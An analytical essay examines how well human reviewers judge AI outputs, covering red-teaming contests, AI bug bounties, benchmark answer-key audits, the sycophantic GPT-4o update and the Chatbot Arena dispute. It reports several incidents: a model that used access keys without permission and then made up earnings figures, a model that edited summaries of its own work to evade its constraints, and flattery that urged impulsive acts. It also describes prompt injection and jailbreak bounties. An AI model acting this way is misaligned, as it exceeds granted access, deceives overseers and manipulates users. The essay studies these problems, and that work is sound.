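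Researchers found that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. People often mention their preferences or speak with authority on a subject, and either can lead a model to agree with them when they are wrong. A judge shouldn't dismiss a submission just because a hacker wrote it, since an ordinary user could get the same reply by accident.

In 2024, the organisers shifted the aim from one-off jailbreaks to major flaws in a model and gave the grand prize to the best single submission, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account. This gives people a reason to spend a whole day on one careful report, but it also makes the number of submissions even less informative.

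### NIST's pilot

In late 2024, NIST ran a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) that separated finding problems from judging them. The evaluation plan assigned trained assessors to judge the conversations that red-teamers and ordinary users produced. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Any adult living in the United States could sign up for the red-teaming, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

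The red-teamers tried to make a chatbot give away the plot of a TV series, suggest food that broke a user's dietary rules, or confidently state false travel information. Each task stood in for something more serious, with TV spoilers, for instance, representing private or dangerous information. This makes judging much easier, because annotators don't need expertise in chemistry to see that a chatbot has revealed an ending. But the pilot's scores alone can't show whether a chatbot that withholds spoilers would also protect personal data.

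Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations, and four of them judged whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST (2025) counts both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations. The uncalibrated results contain 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 verdicts of "unable to determine". The guardrail question didn't apply in another 223 assessments because of the annotator's answer to an earlier question.

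Violations make up 29% of the 630 clear verdicts but 19% of all 964 assessments. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a violation rate of 18%. These 267 verdicts can't include all 630 of the original clear ones, and the missing verdicts may have been the contentious ones, so the drop from 29% to 18% doesn't show that calibration made the annotators more lenient.

NIST also asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how often a success was obvious. The answers rely on memory and on each person's idea of success, but they give some indication of how many attempts failed.

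Annotators' labels and testers' answers both contribute to the application's overall risk score, which runs from 0 to 10. The published examples suggest that the annotators' and testers' scores are averaged for each of the three kinds of test, and the highest average becomes the overall score. One meal planner scored 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 with ordinary users, but 6.30 on eight prompts that NIST had written in advance, so its overall score was 6.30. Using the highest average is cautious, but in this example it meant that nothing the public testers found affected the overall score.

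Users and annotators could also reach different conclusions. The ordinary users of one TV application reported no spoilers, giving a risk score of 0, while the annotators' score for guardrail violations in the same kind of test was 3.26. The users may have missed something, or the annotators may have been counting cases where the chatbot withheld harmless information. A developer with only the average couldn't tell which of these problems to fix.

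The organisers then recruited a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference, in October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the exercises, explain that this team also had to assess how useful a NIST list of AI risks was as a guide to red-teaming. An open contest seems an inexpensive way to find talented testers, but a high score for breaking chatbots is weaker evidence that someone can assess such a list well.

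### Singapore's multicultural challenge

Judging was much harder in Singapore, where testers looked for cultural bias. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, describes an in-person event in November 2024 and an online one that December. Experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology first agreed on the kinds of bias that mattered most in their nine countries. The Indian experts added caste, and the Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to favour older people. The experts then tested four models in English and in their own languages, imitating ordinary users instead of hackers.

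| Event | Participants | Replies flagged | Replies accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person, half a day | 54 experts from 9 countries | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |
| Online, 12 days | 308 people from 7 countries | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

Testers flagged replies they thought were biased and gave their reasons, and a trained annotator decided whether to accept each one. At the in-person event, each country had one annotator for its language, while staff linked to IMDA judged the English replies. IMDA reports about 30 accepted replies per person, which implies around 45 testers, so the 54 participants probably included the nine national annotators.

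The two acceptance rates are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that online participants recognised bias as reliably as the invited experts. The online event covered fewer countries and added Tamil, and the same annotators may not have judged both events. The experts were more productive. An online participant averaged six accepted replies over the 12 days, about a fifth as many as an expert produced in half a day.

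The acceptance rate is the share of flagged replies that an annotator also considered harmful, not a failure rate. No annotator looked at the replies that testers saw and didn't flag, so two of the four counts needed to calculate kappa are missing. If testers overlooked half of the biased replies, the acceptance rate could still be 60%.

IMDA calls annotation the most difficult part of the project and "a highly subjective exercise". Annotators ran short of time, struggled with poor translations and disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". In one borderline case, a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner. The tester flagged this as not regionally inclusive, but IMDA thinks it may be unfair to penalise the model, because many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

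Acceptance rates varied considerably between countries and languages. Each country had only one annotator, so testers in some countries may have flagged more carelessly, or some annotators may have been stricter. Having two annotators from each country judge the same replies independently would help to separate these explanations. IMDA suggests using more annotators for the regional languages.

The same problem affects one of the challenge's main findings. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted replies. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English, while acknowledging that testers' language skills influenced the figure. The conclusion is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence for it because different people judged the English replies and the percentage doesn't account for how many prompts testers tried in each language.

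IMDA stresses how easy it was to elicit bias, because 86.1% of the accepted replies took only one prompt, but the scoring rules probably also influenced this finding. A tester earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points with two and one point with three. The organisers discouraged longer attempts for a good reason, since they wanted to turn the results into automated single-prompt tests, but the percentage therefore partly measures how well testers followed the incentives.

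For the next edition, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and a new subject, data leakage from AI applications. Judges should find leakage easier to assess, because they can often check whether an application revealed information it was supposed to keep private.

### A prize competition with counted attempts

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held one with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymous models to carry out 44 specified harmful behaviours (Gray Swan, 2025). About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and the prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success.

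The organisers counted every attempt, but the 3.4% success rate depends on how persistent the competitors were and does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Someone who fails 99 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 1%, but has also shown that the safeguard can be broken. If every model faced every behaviour, there were 968 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average of 64 successes each. The successes may have been concentrated in the weakest models, so a developer would learn more from the number of combinations that nobody broke and how hard people tried to break them.

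### OpenAI's change of position on bounties

OpenAI has paid outsiders for reporting ordinary security flaws since April 2023, and had rewarded 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But on an earlier version of its bounty page, OpenAI said that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't separate bugs that can be fixed directly, and often take substantial research to address. It sent people who had found a jailbreak to a feedback form and paid them nothing.

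In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but aren't security vulnerabilities. The same team sorts reports for this programme and OpenAI's security bug bounty, and can move a report from one to the other. The safety programme's rules filter out weak reports, but each rule also excludes some real harms.

A report that hidden text can hijack a user's AI agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule keeps the team from spending time on flukes. An attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. But the rule also excludes less reliable attacks, which can still do a great deal of damage. If 10,000 agents read a web page whose instructions hijack only 1% of them, the attacker hijacks 100 agents.

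The announcement doesn't specify how many trials the team should run, which matters for attacks near the threshold. If the team tries each attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of failing, and one with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing.

The "plausible and material harm" rule covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents that aren't elsewhere on the list. It seems reasonable when an agent deletes a user's files, because the harm is obvious. It is harder to satisfy when each incident is small, as when an agent consistently gives slightly worse help to people who write in broken English. Someone reporting this would need evidence from many users, which OpenAI has and an outsider doesn't.

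Under its new programme, OpenAI considers paying for flaws outside the listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and someone can take specific steps to fix them. OpenAI previously excluded all model safety issues because, it said, they lacked a discrete fix. The safety problems it now pays for resemble security bugs, so its position has changed less than the programme's name suggests.

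OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks from its public bounty programme, such as getting a model to be rude or to reveal information that anyone can find with a search engine. Without this rule, the team would probably receive more submissions than it could review. For some biological risks, OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns to which researchers can apply. This limits how many people see dangerous material, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI judges the submissions, and a biologist who discovers a problem between campaigns may be unable to get paid for it.

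The woman in Lisbon whose chatbot answered a suicidal remark with bedtime tips would probably get nothing from this programme. The harm is serious, but there may be no single thing to fix, and the chatbot failed in only seven of 20 repeats. The testers in Singapore who found bias would have much the same difficulty. Two of the programme's three listed categories cover OpenAI's proprietary information and the integrity of its accounts and platform. The integrity category can also protect the public, since it includes ways to evade a ban, but neither category has much to do with what a chatbot tells a vulnerable person.

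Anthropic's bounty for prompt injection likewise covers attacks that a tester can prove. It makes sense for a bounty to pay for failures that are easy to verify, provided the developer also funds a search for failures that are harder to verify. For example, a psychiatrist could review a random sample of conversations without having to prove that any single reply caused material harm.

### Paying for better reports

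OpenAI's separate security programme now also multiplies the basic reward for high-quality reports, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI wants a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and proves its impact, to help engineers develop a fix.

An advantage of rewarding good writing with a multiplier instead of a fixed bonus is that an invalid report still earns nothing, because its basic reward is zero. This matters now that AI tools can easily write long, polished reports, which may not describe a real vulnerability, as curl's maintainers found.

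OpenAI also introduced five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at higher tiers, and extra money for testing newly launched features. Loyalty payments may keep skilled people who know what the company needs, but they do little for someone who happens to find one serious flaw and never reports another. The extra money for new features will draw testers away from older ones, so a rise in reports about a new feature wouldn't show that it is less secure.

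### Standard forms, legal protection and shared disclosure

Longpre and other researchers argued in 2025 for three changes to how outsiders report AI flaws: standard report forms, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to alert other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Standard forms would mainly save time, because existing forms differ so much that someone who found the same flaw in four companies' models might have to write four different reports.

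OpenAI's earlier bounty page offered legal protection (safe harbour) to people who followed its rules. The protection covered research on model safety issues, even though OpenAI wouldn't pay for them. Among other things, testers had to use only their own accounts and stop immediately if they came across anyone else's data.

Testers had to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI allowed them to publish, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Under this rule, a tester who suspects that a competitor's model has the same flaw can't safely pass on the details, so the competitor's users stay exposed in the meantime.

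Developers have reasonable grounds to be cautious about disclosing jailbreaks. Ahmad and colleagues warned that a jailbreak can spread before the developer has dealt with it. If a fix takes months of research, setting a publication date in advance would also be riskier than it is for ordinary software. But these are mainly objections to telling the public too early, not to developers telling one another in confidence.

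### What OpenAI publishes about its own models

Bounties and feedback forms bring reports into a company. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would publish problems that its employees find. It came with six reports about models behaving in ways their developers hadn't intended. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, one of these models couldn't find the earnings figures it had been asked for, used access keys without permission, and then made up the figures.

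Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident and request its publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish incidents that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no deadline for complex cases, which may well include the most serious ones.

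OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the company had already signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI's own framework is voluntary, so nobody outside the company can enforce its deadlines.

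These reports can reveal things that no member of the public could have noticed, because employees can see training runs and unreleased models. But they are just as selective, because an employee has to spot an incident and choose to flag it, and technical staff then have to approve its release. OpenAI warns that the reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. One of the six describes an unreleased model that edited summaries of its own work to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this, but a count of reports would treat them as one event. If OpenAI also published how many runs it had searched, readers could work out how common the behaviour was among those runs.

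### Why counts of reports are not failure rates

A developer receives a report only if a failure happens, somebody notices it, and that person reports it. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month. In 1% of them it gives subtly wrong medical advice, but users notice only 2% of these mistakes and report 10% of those they notice. The developer receives 20 reports about 10,000 failures. In another 0.01% of conversations the chatbot insults the user. Users notice 80% of the insults and report half of those, so the developer receives 40 reports about 100 failures. The insults produce twice as many reports as the wrong medical advice, although they are 100 times rarer.

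The people who send in reports aren't a random sample of users. A bounty attracts people who understand security and have time to spare. A button in the product reaches far more people, but only those who realise that something is wrong will press it. If reports in Portuguese double, the chatbot may have got worse in Portuguese, or a Lisbon newspaper may have told its readers about the button.

A lack of reports is ambiguous for the same reason. If 300 people independently try an attack and all of them fail, the developer can be fairly confident that the success rate of attempts like theirs is below about 1%. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence when the developer doesn't know whether 300 people tried or three.

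Duplicate reports inflate the totals, since 200 reports may describe one flaw. But the overlap between two groups' findings can help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations. Suppose one group of testers finds 40 different flaws and another finds 30, including 12 of the first group's 40, or 30%. If the second group also found 30% of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. The two groups have found 58 between them, which leaves about 42 undiscovered.

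This estimate assumes that the groups worked independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both groups will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also requires the developer to record duplicate reports. OpenAI's earlier bounty page promised credit only to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in its code or configuration. This encourages people to report quickly but gives them little reason to report something they suspect the company already knows.

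To estimate how often a failure occurs, a developer needs a random sample of ordinary conversations and reviewers to judge them. The reviewers can use public reports to learn what to look for. After the Lisbon report, for example, the developer could sample a few thousand long conversations in Portuguese, with suitable privacy protections, and have people check how the chatbot responded to any hints of suicidal thoughts.

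## Cases in which later checks tested the reviewers' verdict

Developers sometimes learn after a review whether the reviewers were right, either from how a released model behaves with millions of users or from other specialists who recheck the approved answers. Such cases come closer to measuring validity than agreement figures do, because the later check adds evidence the reviewers didn't have. They can show how a review system fails. But people investigated the cases below because something seemed wrong, so, like public reports, they can't show how often failures happen.

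### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. OpenAI's experienced model designers also talked to the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check".

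Some of these expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Despite their concerns, OpenAI released the update because the users liked it.

The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Around that time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a weekend was long enough for the problem to reach many of them. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call". Sycophancy can't be scored against an answer key, so this later verdict was also a judgment, but it drew on far more conversations than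 the testers had seen.

The experts' worry was vague and looks prescient only in hindsight, which weakens the evidence that they were right and the crowd was wrong. If testers find something slightly off about most updates, their unease about this one carried little information. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT but doesn't report what testers thought of the others.

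The case against relying on the users is stronger. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that these ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test also measured users' approval, which the model had been trained partly to earn, so the test added much less independent evidence than it seemed to.

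The instructions seem to have been mainly at fault. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written principles for its models discourage it, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people may like a reply that encourages them to do something rash, such as sending a furious email to their boss.

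OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative evidence matters most, but it will be hard to keep unless the company knows how often its testers raise false alarms. It could find out by asking each tester, before every release, to write down the probability that the company will regret launching. A remark like "slightly off" can't be scored afterwards, but a few dozen recorded probabilities would show which testers' concerns are reliable enough to justify a delay.

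### Humanity's Last Exam

The answer key of a benchmark is also a set of expert verdicts, and other experts can recheck it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 very difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. A question went forward only if several leading AI models failed to answer it. One to three reviewers with a graduate degree in the field then graded it against a rubric and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers approved the best questions.

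FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later used its own agent and independent specialists to examine 321 of the chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

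Scale AI, which had organised the exam with the Center for AI Safety, ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Part of the gap between this figure and FutureHouse's may come from how many experts have to object before a question counts as wrong. When one expert's objection was enough, Scale AI's figure for the health-related questions rose from 18% to 25%. FutureHouse's figure also has weaknesses, since published papers can be wrong and FutureHouse had an interest in showing what its agent could do. Even at 18%, nearly one in five official answers was wrong or disputed.

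The reviewers' mistakes seem to be mostly due to limited time and the instructions they were given. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. A biologist with a doctorate may not know an obscure fact about bird anatomy, but could often look it up in an hour.

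The rule that AI models had to fail each question made the reviewers' job harder, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of proposed questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 85% of the sound questions and happen to give the official answer to 5% of the faulty ones. Of 1,000 proposals, about 142 sound questions and 48 faulty ones would reach the human reviewers, so the faulty share would rise from 5% to about a quarter.

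In this example, 19% of proposals get past the models. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them got through, which is also about 19%. However, some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

The incentives also favoured flawed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. A contributor who had made an honest mistake was more likely to get a question past the models than one who hadn't, and so more likely to stay in the running for a prize. Similarly, if a developer builds a safety test only from outputs its raters flagged, the test will include the raters' false alarms along with the real failures.

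The wrong answers hardly mattered at first, when the models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, but they matter more as scores rise. If 18% of the official answers in a subject are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score about 82%, and a model that scores 95% has probably learned some of the wrong answers.

### SWE-bench Verified

Checking code can still require human judgment, even though it is supposed to be easier because anyone can run the code. The benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a description of a real problem in an open-source Python program and asks for a change that solves it. It runs hidden tests to check whether the change works. The program's developers wrote those tests for their own solution, so somebody has to judge whether the tests are fair to other solutions.

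For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then scored each task from 0 to 3, with 3 the most severe, on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either problem, and also discarded tasks with other major problems. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so.

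OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that never appears in the description, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covered a single problem, but its tests came from a change that had solved three. The remaining seven had other faults.

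The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI had picked the ones that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests make models fail, so these tasks were bound to include a disproportionate number of them. At least 16.4% of the whole set is faulty (82 tasks), and the other 362 tasks may have faults too. A model can pass an unfair test by luck, or because it saw the original solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used information about the required detail from the program's release notes. Checking failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because those let wrong solutions pass.

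If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks without having seen the answers, a model that had not seen them could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

It's less obvious what went wrong in 2024, because the reviewers were asked the right question and the rule for combining their scores was strict. The developers didn't necessarily know the programs beforehand, which may have contributed, although OpenAI gave them time to become familiar with the code. The main difficulty was probably that reviewers can notice an unfair test only if they think of a valid solution other than the one they were shown. By 2026, OpenAI could tell from o3's repeated failures which tests to examine.

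If 16.4% of the 540 remaining tasks were faulty, the three developers together missed roughly 88 faulty tasks, compared with the 1,160 or so tasks that OpenAI had discarded. That is at least 7% of all the faulty tasks, and more if some of the discarded ones were sound, as OpenAI thinks likely. If the developers' errors were independent, each would have missed about 41% of the faulty tasks. If they tended to overlook the same kind of fault, each may have missed considerably fewer.

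### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow.

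The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this percentage describes the whole benchmark. It is also higher than the share in the May notice, so the later work apparently did more than remove false alarms.

The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, were no more likely to be faulty than the rest. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the lower tiers (43%). But it removed seven problems from Tier 4 and only five from the lower tiers, perhaps because mistakes in research-level problems are harder to repair.

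According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were "small but critical". Correcting them raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The old version was therefore a reasonable guide to the models' relative ability in mathematics but a poor guide to their absolute ability. If all 147 faulty problems had wrong official answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the old version.

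Epoch doesn't explain in its notices how the errors got through. The most likely reason seems to be time, because a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve and the hardest take days. Checking an answer properly may take nearly as much work as solving the problem, and few people know enough to do it. There is no sign that the contributors had a reason to submit faulty problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, but nothing in Epoch's account links this to the errors.

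Keeping FrontierMath's problems private may have delayed the discovery of the errors. Epoch has published only 12 of the problems, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. But it also prevented outside groups from checking FrontierMath the way FutureHouse checked Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were public. A benchmark's owner could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and outside review by giving a few independent specialists confidential access and paying them for each error they find.

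AI assistance makes such audits much cheaper, but it can also bias them. If auditors use models to decide which problems to recheck, they will tend to find errors that lowered the models' scores and miss those where the models made the same mistake as the problem's author. The corrections will then mostly raise scores.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who mostly agree with experts about which of two replies is better, so later criticism concerned how companies used the votes more than how well people voted. The site let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish a score only for the version they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January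 and March.

Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of many scores tends to be too high. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the model's true level.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that noise.

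LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Votes keep coming in after a model's release, so early luck matters less over time. LMArena estimated an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to about 52%. It also pointed out that Singh and colleagues' much larger estimate came from a simulation in which they had chosen how widely the versions' scores varied. They also report that estimate inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

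Fresh votes remove only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. If the versions really differ, the voters' favourite will stay ahead. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That assumes the voters' favourite is the best model, but users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A company that tries 27 versions on the public and keeps the most popular may unintentionally select for flattery.

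The two sides also argued over how much of the site's data went to open models, meaning those anyone can download. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the true share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public, a total of 38.6%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that access to Chatbot Arena data gives companies an advantage. In its experiment, training a model with a large share of Arena conversations raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that an AI model judges that test, so the result doesn't show what would happen in the public vote. Both sides had something at stake, since LMArena was defending its own product and many of its critics worked for Cohere, a company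 with models on the leaderboard.

The fault in this case lay in the incentives, because companies valued a high rank and the rules let them try for one repeatedly in private. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspected that only some companies knew private testing was allowed.

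The site, now called Arena, has since changed several of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Companies that list a model shortly before its full release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had dropped without notice.

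Arena did not adopt the critics' most important proposals, which were to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. Companies may still test multiple versions privately, subject to the site's capacity, and withdraw a version before it has enough votes for a stable score.

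## Interviews and surveys with the people who do the reviewing

Later audits can show that reviewers made mistakes, but the reviewers know more about their working conditions. Until recently, researchers had rarely asked them. Zhang, Shaw, Anthis and colleagues wrote in a 2024 research workshop proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, that few studies, if any, had examined red-teaming itself and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice. Two interview studies published in 2025 have begun to fill this gap.

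For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked participants to introduce others. The group included in-house testers, engineers who tested alongside their main jobs, two people from outsourcing firms and several university researchers. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

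*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on 26 interviews from 2023 and 2024 and on observation at three public events. Its researchers found interviewees by starting with their own professional networks and then relying on introductions. They spoke to company staff, academics, officials, contracted red-teamers and people who had taken part in events such as DEF CON.

People tend to introduce others with similar experiences, so these interviews can show that something happens but not how often. Neither study lists any participants from a crowdwork platform, so what they report about crowdworkers is second-hand.

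### How practitioners justify who takes part

The practitioners in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* valued knowledge of how AI systems are built, of a field such as medicine, and of what a particular community would find false or offensive. One governance expert was annoyed that companies recruit people with no training in testing and then treat their results as valid. Roxana Daneshjou, a physician and machine-learning researcher, argued that papers testing models on medical exam questions don't reflect the practice of medicine, and that a practising doctor knows where a model is likely to fail. A college student at DEF CON asked a model about her small home town in India and got a reply with no specifics.

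These are good reasons to include each group, but they don't determine how many of each to recruit or whose verdict should count. Those decisions probably depend partly on cost.

Practitioners also said that more familiarity with a system is not always better. Testers who know too little can't tell where to start, while those who know a lot tend to look for failures they have seen before. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs in the training method, where the developers have prepared their defences.

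Experts can know their field without knowing how people in it will use a chatbot. An engineer working on a therapy chatbot said that psychologists had advised the team, but that the psychologists' standard questionnaires often confused or annoyed users when an AI sent them, so the team had to shorten them.

### Pay, deadlines and pressure from managers

A rater who earns 50 cents per reply makes $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each and $60 an hour by spending 30 seconds. A security practitioner in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* said that crowdwork rewards speed over quality for this reason. Anthropic similarly noticed that some workers in its crowd study reused one template, such as a request for an insult for a certain group starting with a certain letter, changing the group and the letter each time. Ten groups and 26 letters would give 260 attacks that test roughly one idea.

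The template attacks are direct evidence that people take shortcuts. There is less evidence about how much a different pay scheme would help, because neither interview study compares reviewers under different schemes. An experiment that had a group review the same outputs, with a random half paid by the hour and the other half by the item, would answer that.

In companies, the pressure often comes from the release date. Eleven participants in the Chinese study said red-teaming starts once the software exists, and four said it happens just before release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework. One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later.

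Another outsourced tester's team broke into an AI weather-prediction system, paused its sensors and made it produce fake disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might be useful for promotion on social media. They later ordered the team to stop, although the defenders could not fix the flaw. Someone who saw only that the record of successful attacks had ended might conclude that the safeguards had started working.

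Managers can also limit what testers look for. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of banned keywords and discussed nothing else. A government project gave its outside expert a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. A chatbot could pass either test and still answer a suicidal remark with bedtime tips, because the tips contain none of the listed terms. A red-teamer at an e-commerce company said her employer was content to be the "second least" compliant on safety, but didn't want to be the least.

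### Repeated exposure to disturbing material

Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his company expected staff to look after their own mental health. A woman who reviewed AI-generated pornography said that men had originally done most of this work, but that managers gradually replaced them with women after some of the men found it harmful.

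Ren and colleagues conclude that red-teaming often falls to students, recent graduates and women. They give several examples of students and recent graduates doing this work, including a team of four part-time interns and a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. The evidence about women is thinner, since it rests mainly on the account of the government project and only two of the 17 participants were women.

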